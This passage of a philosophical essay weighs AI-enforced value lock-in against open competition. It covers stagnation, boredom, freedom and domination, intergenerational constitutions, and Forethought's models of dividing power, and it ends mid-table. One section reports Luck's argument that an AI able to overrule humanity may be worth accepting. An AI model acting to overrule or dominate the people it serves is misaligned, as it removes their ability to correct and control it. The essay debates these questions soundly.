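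The historical evidence is hard to apply to a singleton, because most of the systems that decayed had competitors. People discard old software when something better is available, and neighbours have conquered many weak empires. With no competitor to replace it, a decaying singleton might collapse, or it might keep working badly for a very long time.

Some systems have also renewed themselves from within. The Roman emperor Justinian had the legal code simplified and reorganised, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that a government can throw out bad rules piece by piece without a revolution. Hanson's own best exception is generalist species, which have remained adaptable for eons even though individual animals age and die. A singleton built from simple, replaceable parts might last in the same way. But he suspects that species sacrifice a lot to stay adaptable, and selection has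 removed those that did not. A singleton would have to keep making such sacrifices without the threat of selection.

### Correcting mistakes from inside

A million years of stagnation need not make anyone's life worse if everyone is flourishing and the society has made no serious mistake, though such a world might still lack something valuable. Stagnation does harm when nobody corrects the society's mistakes. For example, a society might stop developing technology so early that nobody could leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, in a billion years or two.

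Moral mistakes may be harder to notice under a singleton. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many past reforms happened because the people being wronged protested, but designers could make digital servants that never complained. Foreign pressure has also helped, as when Britain pushed many countries to abolish slavery, but a singleton would have no outside powers to point out its mistakes.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, so it could suppress every coup but still obey elections. If it also kept different societies within it, as Bostrom suggests, it could replace officials in the societies that did badly. The societies would compete over methods, but none could conquer another, so they would not have to give up their values to survive.

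But elections might reopen the competition over values. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves freely, the values that led to the most copying would gain the most votes. Giving each family of copies a fixed number of votes, as in the earlier proposal, would prevent this. Another objection, from the Cato Institute, is that voters already know too little about national politics and would be even less able to judge a world government.

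Moral reflection would not depend on the number of voters, but it conflicts with the safeguards against value drift. A supervisor that resets any mind whose values change after hearing an argument will also reset a mind that has discovered a real moral mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods could block both drift and moral correction.

A singleton could instead refer proposed changes to several independent panels. Suppose there are five, each with an 80 per cent chance of approving a good change and a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad one. If a change needs four approvals, about 74 per cent of good changes will pass and only 0.7 per cent of bad ones. The panels would need different designs and backgrounds, because identical minds would tend to make the same mistakes.

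Even then, there would be about an even chance that at least one of a hundred bad proposals would pass. This would be tolerable if later panels could reverse it, but they could not reverse a change that abolished the panels. If the chance of such a change were 0.1 per cent each century, the panels would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years. A singleton that wanted to keep correcting itself would therefore have to protect its method of correction as firmly as a locked singleton protects its values.

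## Is a finished perfection better than endless change?

A singleton needs to correct itself only if it can make mistakes. Suppose its values are right, its institutions never decay, and the life it provides is as good as life can be. Every later age would then be as good as the last and much like it. Many people who dislike value lock-in feel such a world would still lack something.

People in this world would still fall in love, argue and play music. Their lives would keep changing, and only the overall way of life would stay the same.

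### Why perfection might be enough

The simplest argument for staying in the best possible state is that any change would make things worse, except a change to a state that is equally good, and there might be several of those. Strickland's *Leibniz on Whether the World Increases in Perfection* (2006) describes how the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz compared a change between two equally good states to turning from music to painting. The enjoyment may be just as great, and the only gain is novelty. Perfection therefore allows such changes but gives no reason for them, unless novelty is valuable in itself.

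The wish for change may also come from present troubles. Ill people want to recover, poor people want to be richer, and nearly everyone can think of something that ought to improve. But someone enjoying a perfect evening usually wants it to last. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something tends to involve wanting to preserve it. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that, on Scheffler's account, each generation might as well hope that its culture never changes.

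Another reason to distrust the wish for change is its evolutionary origin. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which superintelligence has made human effort unnecessary. In a passage that steve.blog (2024) quotes, he suggests that people seek novelty because their ancestors gained useful knowledge and skills that way. Once nobody needed to learn anything, the desire would no longer serve that purpose. But selection shaped most of what people value, so this origin alone does not make novelty worthless.

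### Happiness and boredom

Leibniz thought that happiness requires change. In *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World* (translated 2014), a note from 1689 or 1690, he wrote that staying in the same state, "however elevated", would bring stupor instead of pleasure. In *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason* (1714; English version 2004), he argued that even souls who see God can never be completely happy, because God is infinite and nobody can know him entirely. They should instead keep progressing towards "new pleasures and new perfections".

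This claim might be true of only some minds. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar claim about human beings in an essay about an opera heroine, Elina Makropulos. An elixir has let her live for 300 years, and she is so bored that she refuses to take it again.

Gorman reconstructs Williams's argument in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016). Some desires, such as wanting to eat when hungry, matter only if we are going to be alive anyway. Others, which Williams calls "categorical" desires, give us a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to care for a child or travel the world. If a person could pursue only finitely many categorical desires, and each takes a finite time to exhaust, an immortal will eventually run out of them and have no reason to go on living.

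Aaron Smuts objects that people acquire new desires as old ones fade. John Martin Fischer adds that spells of boredom do not ruin an ordinary life, so they need not ruin an endless one. On Gorman's reading, Williams worries about the lasting boredom of having no projects left, and if the supply of new desires is finite, they would only postpone it. It is doubtful that the supply is finite, since making one scientific discovery after another might never become dull. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual minds might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

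Even if Williams is right about individuals, his argument does not show that a civilisation must keep changing. Suppose a finished world offers 10,000 absorbing projects that take 50 years each. An immortal doing them one at a time would run out after 500,000 years. People who lived for 500 years would have time for only ten, and all 10,000 would be new to someone born a million years later. A civilisation could therefore stay the same while the people in it spent their lives discovering things, but they would have to die or forget.

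Alternatively, designers could remove boredom from people's minds. In *Value is Fragile*, which MacAskill quotes in his Forethought replies to readers, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimised experience. If this seems a terrible waste, then boredom is a response to a real loss, which would remain even if the feeling were removed. However, this mind went wrong because its values left out boredom, so a singleton whose locked values included a dislike of repetition would not make the same mistake.

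Some pleasures may hardly need novelty. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom allows that someone might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades, but suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on that person's 200th birthday, may be worth no less than an earlier one. Williams could answer that nobody stays alive for the sake of tea. That may be true, but a pleasure can make a life better without being a reason to live.

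### Goods that cannot be combined

The argument for remaining in a perfected state assumes that some state is best. In a lecture that Tanner Lectures (2024) put online, the philosopher Leszek Kolakowski jokes that he would like to live deep in a mountain forest, on a lake shore, at the corner of Madison Avenue and the Champs-Élysées, and in a small tidy town. Each of these is attractive, but nobody could live in all of them at once.

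Isaiah Berlin made the point seriously in a 1988 address printed in The New York Review of Books. As a student he had accepted an assumption he found in most great philosophers, that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli shook this belief. Machiavelli thought a state like ancient Rome needed proud and vigorous citizens, and that people who lived by Christian humility could not build one. He did not condemn the Christian virtues, but he thought people had to choose between them and the Roman ones. Berlin found another example in the historian Giambattista Vico, who saw the Homeric Greeks as cruel and oppressive but thought only a society like theirs could have produced the *Iliad*.

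Berlin thought there are many objective values, though not infinitely many, and that people can understand the values of other cultures without sharing them. He did not think values are just matters of taste, like preferring coffee to champagne.

If Berlin is right, any permanent state of the world would leave out some real goods. But a civilisation could have heroic poetry in one age and gentleness in another, or both at once in separate communities. Change over time is necessary only for goods that involve the whole civilisation. For example, a world cannot still be discovering the laws of physics if it already knows them all. Even then, a fixed timetable could give each of these goods its turn. Berlin's argument is therefore a better objection to a single unchanging way of life than to a permanent plan.

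If neither the Roman world nor the Christian one is better, moving from one to the other is neither progress nor decline. This also weakens the claim that any change from perfection is a loss.

### Does the shape of history matter?

Even if every moment is as good as possible, some other history might be better as a whole. In a letter of 1715, Leibniz drew the possibilities as shapes. A rectangle stood for a world that is always equally perfect, a triangle for one that has improved since its beginning, and a hyperbola for one that has been improving from all eternity. He wrote that year that he could not yet see how reason could decide between them. Earlier, in the note of 1689 or 1690, he had written that the world keeps improving, but a paper from the mid-1690s that Strickland translates leans towards constant perfection.

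A numerical example shows when preferring a rising history requires value in the shape itself. Suppose history has five ages.

| History | Value of each age | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 |
| Rising | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 300 |
| Falling | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 300 |
| Rising from a lower start | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 250 |

Someone who only adds up the value of each age will be indifferent between the first three histories. Someone who prefers the rising history to the constant one must value something besides the total, which might be the rising history's higher peak. Derek Parfit, whom Knutzen quotes, described people who think that the highest achievements in science and art matter most. The falling history has the same peak as the rising one, so anyone who thinks the falling one is worse must care about the order.

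Preferring the history that rises from a lower start to the constant one means giving up 50 units for its shape or its peak. Suppose only shape matters, and each unit of improvement from the first age to the last adds k units of value:

Value = total + k × (last age − first age)

The constant history is worth 300 and the lower rising one is worth 250 + 80k, so the rising one is better if k is above 0.625.

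If the rise continued, the lower rising history would not need this bonus to overtake the constant one. A sixth age worth 110 would bring the two level at 360, and a seventh worth 130 would put the rising history ahead by 490 to 420. Progress may seem attractive partly because people imagine it continuing, and so imagine a larger total.

If no age can be worth more than 100, a rising history cannot overtake a finished perfection in this way. Constant perfection totals 500 over five ages. The history that rises from 20 to 100 totals 300 and can then only stay at 100, so it never makes up the difference. The rising history is better only if k is above 2.5. Even then, the bonus is a reason to reach perfection slowly, since both histories end up equally static. Our own history also began far below perfection, so it would still have risen steeply if a singleton made the world perfect tomorrow.

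Knutzen gives a fuller account of why history's direction might matter. He argues that human extinction would be bad partly because it would leave important business unfinished. Art has no obvious goal, so people can continue it but never complete it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation brings it closer. Knutzen argues that this progress has value beyond anything it adds to people's welfare. He imagines a long future with little cultural achievement and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future has more total welfare, but the shorter one seems more meaningful.

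Knutzen considers the objection that a pattern in history might have no more value than a human chain of lights that would look beautiful from space but that nobody will ever see. He replies that science differs from the lights because people take part in it, care whether it succeeds, and pursue something worth having. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the value depend on what people achieve, so a history whose numbers happened to rise would gain no value from its shape alone.

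If we extend this argument from extinction to lock-in, a lot depends on when the lock-in happens. A singleton that stopped scientific research to protect its stability would leave important business unfinished, but one that completed the research before fixing its way of life would not. Knutzen accepts that this kind of value is bounded, and that his argument would no longer apply if humanity reached a stable point with no valuable goals left. New projects may arise, but his view does not require people to keep inventing them.

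### Four kinds of open-endedness

People who praise an open future may mean that it offers novelty, improvement, unpredictability or the power to revise. Something can have one of these without another. A kaleidoscope keeps making new patterns that are no better than the old ones. A pupil who works through a textbook improves in a way that a teacher can predict. A roulette wheel is unpredictable even though every number has come up before. A club that can amend its rules but never wants to still has the power to revise them.

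Open competition guarantees change as long as rivals are gaining and losing ground. Some of this change will be new, and much will be hard to predict. It may not be improvement, since the fittest minds are not necessarily the best ones, and the novelty may run out if competition ends in a stable equilibrium. The rivals may also have little power to change course, if any that tried would lose to the others.

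A locked singleton cannot change its basic values, but those values can require almost any pattern of events. Its founders might decree that no age may closely resemble an earlier one, or that every generation must have something new to master. They could use lotteries to choose which styles of art or kinds of city to try next. Life could feel unpredictable even under a detailed plan, just as a novel can surprise its readers although its author knows the ending. The singleton could therefore lock in most of what Leibniz, Williams and Yudkowsky ask for.

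A value-locked future could not include the power to revise its basic values. That power is a safeguard against the founders' mistakes, but if their values are right, using it would only do harm. Someone might still want people to have the power for the sake of their freedom, but that is different from wanting the future to keep changing.

### How long could change last?

No physical civilisation with finite resources could change in new ways forever. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information, and a memory of n bits can be in only 2ⁿ states. If Bekenstein is right, a civilisation with finite resources has only finitely many distinguishable states, and would eventually have to repeat one if it lasted forever. It could not improve forever either, because any ranking of finitely many states has a top.

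Leibniz avoided this limit by appealing to infinity. He thought matter is infinitely divisible, so there would always be sleeping parts of the world left to awaken. He also thought souls could never finish learning about God. Without something inexhaustible, progress must eventually stop.

A mind that stores 10¹⁵ bits still has 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states, a number with about 300 trillion digits. No civilisation could go through more than a tiny fraction of them before its energy ran out. But nearly all of them would differ only in ways that nobody cared about, like copies of a book that each have one comma in a different place. Nobody knows how many ways of life differ in ways that matter. If there were a billion, and each lasted 10,000 years, trying them all would take ten trillion years, about as long as the longest-lived stars will shine.

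Great discoveries may run out much sooner. In another passage that steve.blog quotes, Bostrom expects objective interestingness to peak around the time machine superintelligence arrives. Later generations can still create new songs and games, but they cannot rediscover that the stars are distant suns or that living things evolved unless people forget. Rivalry would not change this. It might keep history eventful through wars and shifts of power, but such events would probably be less interesting to the people living through them than to those reading about them.

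If the number of important discoveries is limited, a civilisation that values making them might want to spread them out over time. A singleton could leave some questions for later generations and forbid its machines to answer them early. Rival powers would find this much harder, because any power that delayed a useful discovery would risk falling behind one that did not.

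## Which future leaves people freer?

Some people would want a world's inhabitants to be able to revise its values even if those values were right, because they think free people should have that power. Freedom can mean at least three things, and which of the two futures leaves people freer depends on the meaning used.

### Open doors and doorkeepers

Suppose Ana wants to leave her job and become a farmer. If nobody would stop her, she has freedom from interference. But she can't afford any land, so she lacks effective freedom, which is the ability to live as she chooses. Then a rich neighbour lends her a field that he may take back whenever he likes. She can now farm, but philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, would say that the neighbour dominates her. On their view, people are free only if they don't live at anyone's mercy, however kind that person may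 be.

Isaiah Berlin compared freedom from interference to a set of open doors. All the doors must be open, not just the one a person wants to use, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees but adds that no doorkeeper must be able to shut a door at will. If a doorkeeper's good will were enough, people could free themselves by flattering the doorkeeper, which seems as absurd as the prisoner's method.

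Restrictions do not always involve domination. A tax restricts people, but it does not put them at anyone's mercy if they can effectively challenge it. Poverty alone does not give anyone power over Ana either. But Pettit thinks that a person who can't take an option cannot be free in that choice, so Ana would need a field of her own.

### Living by permission

A benevolent singleton could prevent violence, make everyone richer than anyone is today, and otherwise leave people alone. People under it would have more effective freedom than anyone in history and would face very little interference. Yet they might all have that freedom only by its permission. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) distinguishes private domination by other people from public domination by the state. A benevolent despot can protect people from private domination, but they remain under public domination because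 that protection depends entirely on the despot's good will.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to a superintelligent machine that cares about people, and argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets. For Sparrow, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must listen to people's arguments, and people must be able to stop rulers who fail to convince them, if necessary by overthrowing the government.

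Bostrom's singleton can defeat every threat to its supremacy, but it dominates its subjects only if they do not control it. A world republic, for example, can be a singleton. If its citizens could dismiss any government, they would hold supreme power together, and no official would be their master. A locked singleton always dominates its citizens to some degree, because they can't change its basic values even if they elect every official.

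A machine with permanently kind values would not turn cruel, as a king might. Sparrow thinks people would still be at the machine's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If someone could, the machine would be more like a fixed constraint on people than a ruler who decides what to allow. But the founders would have chosen that constraint, so people would still be living under the founders' will.

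Some philosophers think freedom from interference already explains what is wrong with having a kind master. Jonah Goldwater argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference actually involve interference. For instance, a slave may have to please a kind master to keep that kindness, which removes the option of living well without pleasing anyone. This is a good answer for most real masters, but it does not cover a singleton that would stay kind whatever its subjects did, because that singleton would not remove any of their options. So the two theories disagree most about the kind of singleton that supporters of a singleton hope for.

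Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that domination may be worth accepting. Luck argues that if we should never want a power that could overrule us, we should also hope that God does not exist. Luck then imagines a humanity corrupted by luxury that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. In one future, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In another, the AI can overrule people and stops them. Luck considers the second future better, even though the AI dominates humanity, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with being overruled for the right reasons.

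This is a good argument that other things matter besides freedom, and Luck accepts that the loss of freedom is real. Luck also cites an argument that parents should be able to dominate their children, but only as much as good care requires. This comparison gives less support to a singleton, because children outgrow the need for their parents' control, while a permanent singleton would never give up its power.

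### Compulsion without a ruler

No one rules all of a competitive world, but people in it may still have little choice about how to live, like Alexander's rats, which had to give up art or die out. Pettit points out that states are in a similar position. If a state dissolved itself, another would take over its territory, so each one helps maintain a system that no single state can leave.

Suppose a small power would rather spend its money on music than on weapons. If a neighbour would invade and take its territory once it disarmed, the neighbour's power to do so is domination, even if it never makes a threat. If nobody would attack, the music lovers might still own a smaller share of the world each century, like Bostrom's hobbyists. Nobody would then be interfering with them or controlling them, and natural selection could not dominate them, because Pettit holds that only agents can dominate.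 They would still lose effective freedom, because they could not have both their music and a lasting share of influence.

Impersonal pressure can also help some people dominate others. If competition drives wages down to subsistence, a worker who can't afford a week without pay must put up with almost anything from an employer. Pettit calls this structural domination and thinks protecting people from those who dominate them will often require changing such conditions first.

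People can still live under a local despot when no one rules the world. In Pettit's ideal world of many states, no people is dominated by its own state or by another state, an international agency or a multinational company. A competitive future could include both domestic and foreign domination. If a hundred powers have equal populations and ninety are despotic, 90 per cent of people live under a despot. A despotic singleton would raise this to 100 per cent, while a singleton controlled by its citizens could reduce it to zero. Nozick's right of exit would help people in the ninety despotic powers only if someone enforced it and another power let them in.

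Competition might eventually select for people who want only what survival requires. They would never feel compelled, but their freedom would resemble that of a prisoner who has learned to like prison. A singleton could produce the same result by designing contented subjects.

### Jefferson and Madison on perpetual constitutions

The founders of a locked singleton would decide for everyone born after them. The classic argument about whether one generation may do this began in 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that one generation has no more authority over the next than one independent nation has over another. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that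 time, and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force, not of right.

Later generations can repeal old laws, but Jefferson argued that a power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent the majority from getting its way.

Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790 that a government needing renewal so often would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions, and might leave the country with no government at all. Property would also lose value as each expiry date approached. Madison thought the living owed something to the dead, who had improved the land, and that debts could benefit people not yet born, as when a country borrows to repel an invader. But the living should not have to pay more than they had gained. He also argued that people tacitly agree to old laws if they do not object. Without tacit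 agreement, even majority rule would lose its basis, because everyone who came of age would have to agree to it expressly.

Madison is more convincing than Jefferson about ordinary constitutions, but his reply gives little support to a locked singleton. Silence signals agreement only if objecting could make a difference, and nobody's objection could change locked values. It would also be hard to keep the burdens on later people below their gains. Jefferson imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa and squandered it, on condition that after 19 years France would pay 12.5 per cent interest every year for ever. The French would then pay the equivalent of the whole loan every eight years without reducing the debt. Founders who had ended war could argue that every generation benefits from the peace, but that would justify only the rules that peace requires, not a complete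 set of values.

Rules meant to help later generations can also limit their freedom. *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism*, a paper on constitutional provisions that protect future interests, notes that constitutions are difficult to amend, so such provisions may threaten later generations' sovereignty and stop them from adapting the rules to new circumstances.

Jefferson's rule would need changing if people stopped dying. Under his rule, a law expires when most of the adults who were alive when it was made have died. If nobody died and the population doubled every century, three-quarters of the population would be newcomers after 200 years, but the law would never expire. To protect newcomers, a law's term would have to depend on how many people had arrived since it was made.

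Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, doubts that the dead can rule the living. Ruling involves enforcing rules as well as making them, and the dead cannot catch or punish anyone. They can only leave rules that the living may change or ignore. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) reply that the dead can rule through later officials who treat inherited laws as reasons for action and have the power to enforce them.

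On both accounts, inherited rules have force only while living people cooperate. A singleton run by machines would not need that cooperation. If the founders' wishes were carried out by machines that never aged and whose goals never changed, those wishes would stay in force even if everyone alive rejected them. The founders would then have far more control over later people than anyone who has written a constitution has had.

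The complaint about domination does not require that anyone be worse off. A child born into slavery is a slave, even though that child might never have existed without slavery. The complaint can therefore apply even though it may be hard to say that the founders harmed anyone born later, since the two futures would have almost no inhabitants in common.

### Does competition treat later people better?

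Competition would also determine what happens to later people without their consent. Beckman (2016), in *Power and future people's freedom*, argues that constitutions can, under certain conditions, allow one generation to dominate later ones, but that climate change does not. Suffering from ancestors' emissions does not make people subject to those ancestors' power to interfere. Competition resembles climate change in this respect, because it can affect later generations without anyone using it to control them.

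Gosseries questions whether the difference between rules and physical facts that restrict people should matter so much. Destroying an island keeps future people off it more reliably than a law against landing there. If a rule and a physical fact restrict people equally, it is unclear why we should object more to the rule.

The difference does not matter for effective freedom, and a permanent competitive equilibrium could leave people with fewer ways to live than a generous locked constitution. A republican can answer that the law subjects some people to the will of others, while the loss of the island does not. But if people today could restrain competition and chose not to, they would share responsibility for where it led. The better argument for competition is that its effects may still be reversible. Until it reaches a permanent equilibrium, the rivals might agree to limit it, whereas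 the subjects of a locked singleton could never change its values.

### How much freedom matters

If freedom is one good among others, enough of something else can outweigh it. Suppose a singleton dominates everyone but gives them an average wellbeing of 90, while in a competitive world the average is 60 and half the people live free from domination. If this freedom adds d to the value of each of those people's lives, the competitive world is better when

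60 + 0.5d > 90

so d must be above 60. Freedom from domination would have to matter as much as all the wellbeing in an average life there. If the competitive world's average wellbeing were 80, d would only have to be above 20.

Freedom might instead be a limit on what anyone may do, however good the results. On this view, nobody may impose a locked singleton on the world. The limit cannot require future people's consent because, as Gosseries notes, there is no way to involve them in present decisions. Requiring their consent would forbid competition as well as lock-in, and nearly everything else that affects them. A more workable limit would forbid people from permanently taking away their descendants' power to decide. It would rule out imposing a locked singleton or starting competition that nobody could later stop, but it would allow a self-revising singleton. But this limit applies to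 actions, so it does not by itself show which of two existing futures is better.

The third possibility is that freedom matters only as a means to welfare. On this view, a reliably kind singleton's power would not be bad in itself. Pettit explains why republicans disagree. Pleasure requires only that things actually go well, but freedom from domination requires that people would stay safe from interference even if others turned hostile. Someone who cares only about welfare still has reasons to value freedom. The singleton may not stay kind, people who fear their rulers find it hard to plan, and Mill's experiments in living help people discover what is good for them. These reasons weaken as the singleton becomes more trustworthy and better informed.

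### Legitimacy and the value of a future

A defender of the singleton can reply that many of these objections concern its legitimacy, or right to rule, and not how good the future is. Suppose two worlds are identical from the year 3000 onwards, but one began with a fair vote and the other with a coup. The coup was wrong, but a child born in the year 5000 has the same life in both. A fair vote could also lead to a miserable world. Forethought's estimate of how widely people should share power covers only the value of the outcome, and Forethought notes separately that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that many ways to achieve it are illegitimate.

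If everyone alive voted for a locked singleton, it might begin legitimately, but domination lasts as long as the ruler's power does, so the voters' distant descendants would still live under a power they could not dismiss. Anyone who thinks this makes the descendants' lives worse can count that harm when judging the future's value.

The way a singleton begins is also evidence of how it will rule. Forethought warns that many ways of concentrating power tend to favour the wrong people. Suppose one in ten potential rulers is cruel, and cruel people are five times as likely as others to stage a successful coup. About 36 per cent of successful coup leaders would then be cruel (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36). So even someone who gave legitimacy no weight should expect a singleton that began with a coup to rule worse than one that didn't.

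## How many should share power?

A coup also leaves very few people in power, so only a few moral views influence how the future turns out. If powerholders (people or groups with a real share of control over the future's resources) can make deals, their disagreements may help each of them get more of what they want, although disagreements also give them more to fight about.

### Trading with people who disagree

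In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. This is a moral trade because both think it makes the world better. People with opposite views can trade too. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, they can both give to Oxfam instead without changing the balance between the campaigns.

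MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia and care little about distant galaxies, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. The utilitarians give up only one of about 20 billion galaxies.

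Sometimes two groups can get what they want from the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If this gave each group 90 per cent of what it could have got from all the resources, both would prefer it to splitting the resources equally.

Trade fails when two groups both want every galaxy and nothing they could make together would satisfy both. Suppose Annie and Bob each want to fill the universe with worshippers, but of different gods. Every galaxy that goes to one is a loss to the other. Either would gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, even though Annie and Bob have more similar values. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this problem to be common between linear views, because each view's best use of a galaxy is likely to be very specific.

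### A few people with the right values

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many powerholders would be best. It starts by dividing people into three kinds. "Bodhisattvas" have the right values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote them. "Rivals" also want vast resources, but for incompatible goals, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Nearly everyone else is an "easygoer", who wants little beyond the Milky Way.

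Now suppose someone auctions off space. The easygoers bid up prices near home, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

B / (B + R)

If there are no bodhisattvas, the share is zero.

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. Each randomly chosen powerholder then has a 0.9998 chance of being neither, so with N powerholders the expected share is

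½ × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ)

This is 0.01 per cent for one powerholder, about 1 per cent for 100, 9 per cent for 1,000 and 43 per cent for 10,000. It then levels off at 50 per cent, because extra powerholders add rivals as fast as they add bodhisattvas.

The whole gain comes from easygoers letting others have the distant galaxies. If all powerholders kept equal shares of space and used them only for their own purposes, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be 0.01 per cent however many powerholders there were. Without trade, having many powerholders is therefore no better on average than having one randomly chosen dictator, although the outcome is less variable.

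The gain also depends on rivals being rare. If one person in ten were a rival, the expected share could never exceed about 0.1 per cent, and adding powerholders beyond the first few dozen would hardly help. Rivals might become more common as people get richer, since some private wants never level off. So it may be easier to agree on a division of space before everyone is enormously rich.

Nobody knows how rare bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those start with the right intuitions. Multiplying the low guesses gives one bodhisattva in a million people, and multiplying the high ones gives one in four. If rivals are roughly as rare as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders keeps helping until there are between 100,000 and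 a million.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Many people might want distant galaxies for incompatible purposes and still share some weaker wishes. In the post *Moral public goods*, Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only one cent to a noble. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants get $1,000, which is worth $10 to each noble. Every noble would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would give alone. Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for something that people value for moral reasons but nobody will fund alone. The variety of lives in the universe could also be a moral public good.

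Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a civilisation of flourishing people, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. Without an agreement, they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person sees a million galaxies filled with something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

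More generally, suppose each of N people values a unit of the shared good m times as much as a unit of their private good. A deal in which everyone gives up one private unit brings each person N shared units, worth m × N. It is worthwhile if

N ≥ 1/m

so if m is a thousandth, at least 1,000 people must take part. Forethought's best guess is that m could lie anywhere between one in a million and one, with each tenfold range equally likely. Ten powerholders would then have a one in six chance of being enough, a thousand would have an even chance, and a million would always be enough.

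These deals are hard to make because each person would prefer that everyone else contribute. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs gives them all a reason to sign, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If the contract needs only 90 per cent of them, people are tempted to leave it to others. In Forethought's model of such a contract, 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their private good reach the threshold only about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a value of 0.001 per cent, the contract almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would pay $1 for something worth $900 to them. Someone who expected such deals might change their values so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

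Dividing power can make things worse if people don't coordinate. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for private use and after that cares only about the shared good. A dictator would spend 999 units on the shared good, but 500 equal owners acting separately would each keep one unit and spend only 500 in total. Forethought therefore thinks the best method it knows is a government that taxes people to pay for the shared goods they vote for.

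The argument for dividing power is weaker if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on good causes regardless of how much it achieves, as many now seem to do. A deal that made the shared good cheaper would then change nothing. People might also prefer deals within smaller groups. Someone who values their nation's glory a hundred times as much as the universal good would gain more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all ten billion people. And the shared good might be worthless or bad, for example if people shared a wish to punish wrongdoers too harshly.

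A dictator might also have a reason to fund shared goods. If the universe contains a huge number of distant civilisations, some of their decision-makers may reason much as the dictator does. The dictator's choice to fund a shared good would then be evidence that they would fund it too, even though the dictator could not influence them. On this reasoning, even one person could take part in an enormous trade. But many philosophers deny that such evidence is a reason to act.

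### Critics and destroyers

Powerholders with different values may also improve one another's thinking, because equals have less reason to flatter than a dictator's advisers do. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to one another instead of withdrawing to their own followers and AIs that flatter them.

A larger group might also include someone who holds a rare view with an important insight, such as a kind of moral good that everyone else has overlooked. That person could develop the view and persuade others. But a powerholder could find the same insight by asking superintelligent advisers to work out the strongest case for every known moral view and to invent millions of others. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people would do this, so this argument gives little reason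 to have more than 10,000 powerholders.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone who would ruin the future for everyone. A destroyer might start a wasteful race through space or try to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Some might do this because they wanted the result, and others because they had threatened to do it and had to follow through.

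Suppose one person in a million is a destroyer and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. With bodhisattvas and rivals still at 1 in 10,000 each, the expected share of possible value becomes:

| Powerholders | Without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
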